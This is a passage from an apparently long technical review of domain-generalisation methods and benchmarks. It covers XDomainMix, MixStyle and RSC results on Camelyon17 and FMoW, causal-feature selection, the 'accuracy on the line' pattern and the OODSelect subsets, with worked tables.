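The paper describes the FMoW score only as "worst-group accuracy", but the groups must be the regions, because the ERM figure is identical to Koh and colleagues' worst-region result. Fish is an enforcement method that encourages the gradients of different domains to point the same way. RSC deletes the most strongly activated features during training, rather than mixing features, so the network has to use others.

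Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain XDomainMix's lead over ERM on Camelyon17. If each figure is the mean of ten runs, the 10.6-point lead is 4.7 standard errors. On the same assumption, MixStyle trails ERM by 2.7 standard errors, and XDomainMix leads LISA by only 1.7. The ERM figure comes from another source, but the XDomainMix team's training code does not seem to explain the gain either, because DSU scored about the same as ERM when run with that code.

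MixStyle's poor result is surprising because Koh and colleagues cite evidence that staining causes most of the variation between hospitals in data like these, and channel statistics should capture differences in staining. One possible explanation is that the statistics also carry evidence of the tumour. Tumour nuclei are often larger and darker, so exchanging intensity between patches could blur the difference between the classes. MixStyle also did worse than the baseline on brain scans in the Alzheimer's experiments described earlier. But the result depends heavily on which layers exchange statistics, and one set of runs on one hospital can't show whether MixStyle's assumption is wrong or the method was applied at the wrong layers.

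It is also unclear whether XDomainMix gains by exchanging the right features. On Camelyon17, almost any disturbance of the features helped. RSC gained 6.7 points without exchanging anything. In the XDomainMix ablation, mixing only the components specific to both class and domain reached 78.3%, mixing only those specific to the domain alone reached 79.1%, and mixing both reached 79.6%. Adding the discarding step raised this to 80.9%. On FMoW, the whole gain came from the discarding step. That step resembles RSC more than an exchange, yet RSC gained almost nothing on FMoW, so the choice of what to discard may matter.

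The paper's own measure of invariance does not predict how methods rank in accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17 either. DSU had the smallest distance between same-class features from different hospitals, 0.07, and did no better than ERM. Fish had by far the largest, 3.95, and beat ERM by more than four points.

All the Camelyon17 networks in the table started from random weights. By contrast, Galstyan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen, pretrained features, and it was 92.3% accurate at the test hospital. Robey and colleagues, who use a generative model to constrain predictions, report 93.3%. Both are close to the 93.2% that ERM reaches at hospitals it has trained on. For this task, better features or a good model of staining may help more than any exchange or penalty applied to features learned from scratch.

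### Why ignoring unstable features can cost accuracy

The negative results so far could mean that the methods fail to remove spurious features, or that removing them does not help on these tests. Tabular data make it easier to distinguish these explanations, because a researcher can choose which columns the model sees.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics. For each task, they selected features that plausibly cause the outcome, on the theory that causal relations should hold everywhere. Models using all available features consistently did better in new domains than models using only these features.

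Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income data, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features hardly changed between domains. A model restricted to causal features therefore discarded stable information and kept unstable information. Either the causal and non-causal labels were wrong, or unmeasured causes varied between domains. In both cases, the earlier study tested a particular choice of columns more than the principle of keeping what is stable.

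They also simulated a case where the principle does pay. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** holds the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features wins. When it becomes −1, the model with x alone wins.

The values in between are more informative. Take a single non-causal feature r, let a and b both be 1, and give x, r and the noise independent values with variance 1. The model with all features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with x alone has 1 + s²:

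| Strength s in the new domain | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Ignoring the unstable relation is better only once the relation has lost half its strength, so a feature can be worth using even if it fails every invariance test.

### Accuracy on the line

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a benchmark's shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and calls a benchmark *misspecified* if it does not meet them. An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition informally, as a requirement that the spurious correlation reverse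 in the new domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

The balanced coloured digits make this concrete. Suppose a model follows colour on some share of the images, picked at random, and shape on the rest. Its accuracy depends on how often colour agrees with the label in the held-out domain:

| Share of images where the model follows colour | Source accuracy | Held-out, colour agrees 80% | Held-out, colour agrees 75% | Held-out, colour agrees 10% |
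|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 10% |

A held-out domain reveals that a model relies on colour only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. Above 75%, the model that relies most on colour does best on the held-out domain, and higher source accuracy goes with higher held-out accuracy.

This last pattern is known as *accuracy on the line*. The 2021 paper *Accuracy on the Line* found it across a wide range of models and datasets, including FMoW and iWildCam. Many researchers welcomed it because it suggests that improving a model on familiar data also improves it elsewhere. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a benchmark showing this pattern does not test whether a model resists shortcuts, because the pattern disappears when their conditions hold. They audited leading datasets and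 found the pattern in most of them.

Few datasets meet the condition, though the coloured digits with reversed colours do so by construction. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, the researchers also name CivilComments as a dataset where spurious correlations are a concern. In their medical example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a classifier that has learned to look for tubes will miss the patients who still need one. To find more such cases, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an established correlation.

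CivilComments is also the only WILDS dataset where the specialised methods clearly beat ERM. This fits the argument, although the improvement came from giving rare groups more weight.

The link between the line and shortcuts depends on which models one compares. For example, a weak model might classify shape correctly 65% of the time and ignore colour, while a stronger one classifies shape correctly 75% of the time but follows colour instead on a tenth of the images. The stronger model is more accurate both on the source data and when colour is reversed, where it scores 68.5% against 65%. The two models therefore lie on a rising line, even though following colour lowers the stronger model's accuracy on the reversed data by 6.5 points. A varied collection of networks, some simply better than others, could hide harmful shortcuts in this way.

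*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that label noise can turn the correlation negative on coloured digits and on FMoW if the networks fit the noisy labels. If training stops before they do, the correlation stays positive. Whether a dataset shows accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on the models and how they are trained, and a benchmark with a positive correlation under clean labels may not have one with the labels a real hospital has.

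### Failures inside a good average

A dataset can also show the line overall while containing many images that break it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such images with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different networks on the same source domains.
2. Record each network's source accuracy and which held-out images it classifies correctly.
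3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with source accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on networks that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. In CivilComments the examples are comments instead of images.

| Held-out data | Examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
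| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one of its four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the TerraIncognita location, the correlation is 0.89 over all images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The subset includes partly hidden animals and infrared photographs, while the remaining images resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. On the X-rays, networks that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. PACS has hardly any images where this happens, which fits the view that its domains differ mainly in appearance.

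The two Camelyon17 hospitals also differ considerably, so a result at one test hospital, such as XDomainMix's 80.9%, may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues' proposal to test each model on several held-out domains would help check this.

The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero in the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone does not produce the effect. The effect was weaker but still present when the search and the check used networks with different architectures. Picking the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not find these subsets.

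Still, the shares in the table probably overstate the harm. A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. If accuracy on a subset falls from 70% to 69% as source accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the correlation can be −1 despite the small loss. Wrong labels in the test set can also inflate the shares, because a better network disagrees with them more often and is marked wrong each time. A few thousand mislabelled images, combined with others on which all networks do about equally well, could form a large subset with a negative correlation. The trend on identifiable groups of patients is more convincing evidence than the size of the subset.

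Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets are hard to explain. Tissue slides come with little information about the patient, and a network may use signals that people cannot see.

### Reinterpreting the losses and the gains

If a shortcut still works in the held-out domain, a method that removes it perfectly will score lower than ERM. In the table of coloured digits, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new domain, the ideal shape-only model scores five points lower than ERM. The same effect could also explain why CORAL and IRM score slightly lower than ERM on FMoW, so those results do not show that the penalties fail to remove spurious features.

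Misspecified benchmarks can explain some of the negative results, but they do not show that the penalties work. On RxRx1, IRM reached 8.2% accuracy compared with ERM's 29.9%, a gap that looks more like failed training than the loss from giving up a useful shortcut. Misspecification also cannot explain the results on the coloured digits, where the test does expose the shortcut. IRM and V-REx did no better than ERM there when researchers chose the settings using source data.

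The same argument makes the claimed gains weaker evidence for invariance. On a dataset with accuracy on the line, anything that generally improves a network tends to raise held-out accuracy. LISA and XDomainMix gained more than three points in FMoW's worst region, and ordinary regularisation might account for all of it. Reporting source accuracy beside held-out accuracy would help separate the two explanations. In CrossNorm's street-scene results, for example, the score fell on the game images and rose on real photographs, as one would expect if the network had stopped using something that worked only in the game. The case for invariance is weaker when both scores rise, because general improvement could also explain that.

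A developer may not care about the explanation. If WILDS resembles the shifts that occur in practice, three points of accuracy in the worst region are worth having, and if shortcuts usually keep working, it makes sense for a model trained with ERM to use them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious, and answer that a bias such as the link between occupation and gender can persist in every dataset and still harm the people it misdescribes. This seems right for medicine, where a hospital is responsible for each group of patients. It is less persuasive for wildlife photos, where an ecologist may accept more errors at night in return for better counts overall.

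No single test is likely to settle which methods work. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that bring in new kinds of image from shifts that change how features relate to the label, and found that methods that beat ERM on one usually have limitations on the other. Dong and colleagues note the NICO++ creators' view that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The subsets found by OODSelect are public, so researchers can now test a method on images on which models with higher source accuracy have tended to do worse. The WILDS and XDomainMix comparisons predate these subsets, and testing whether XDomainMix's ten-point gain on Camelyon17 extends to the patches in them would take little effort.
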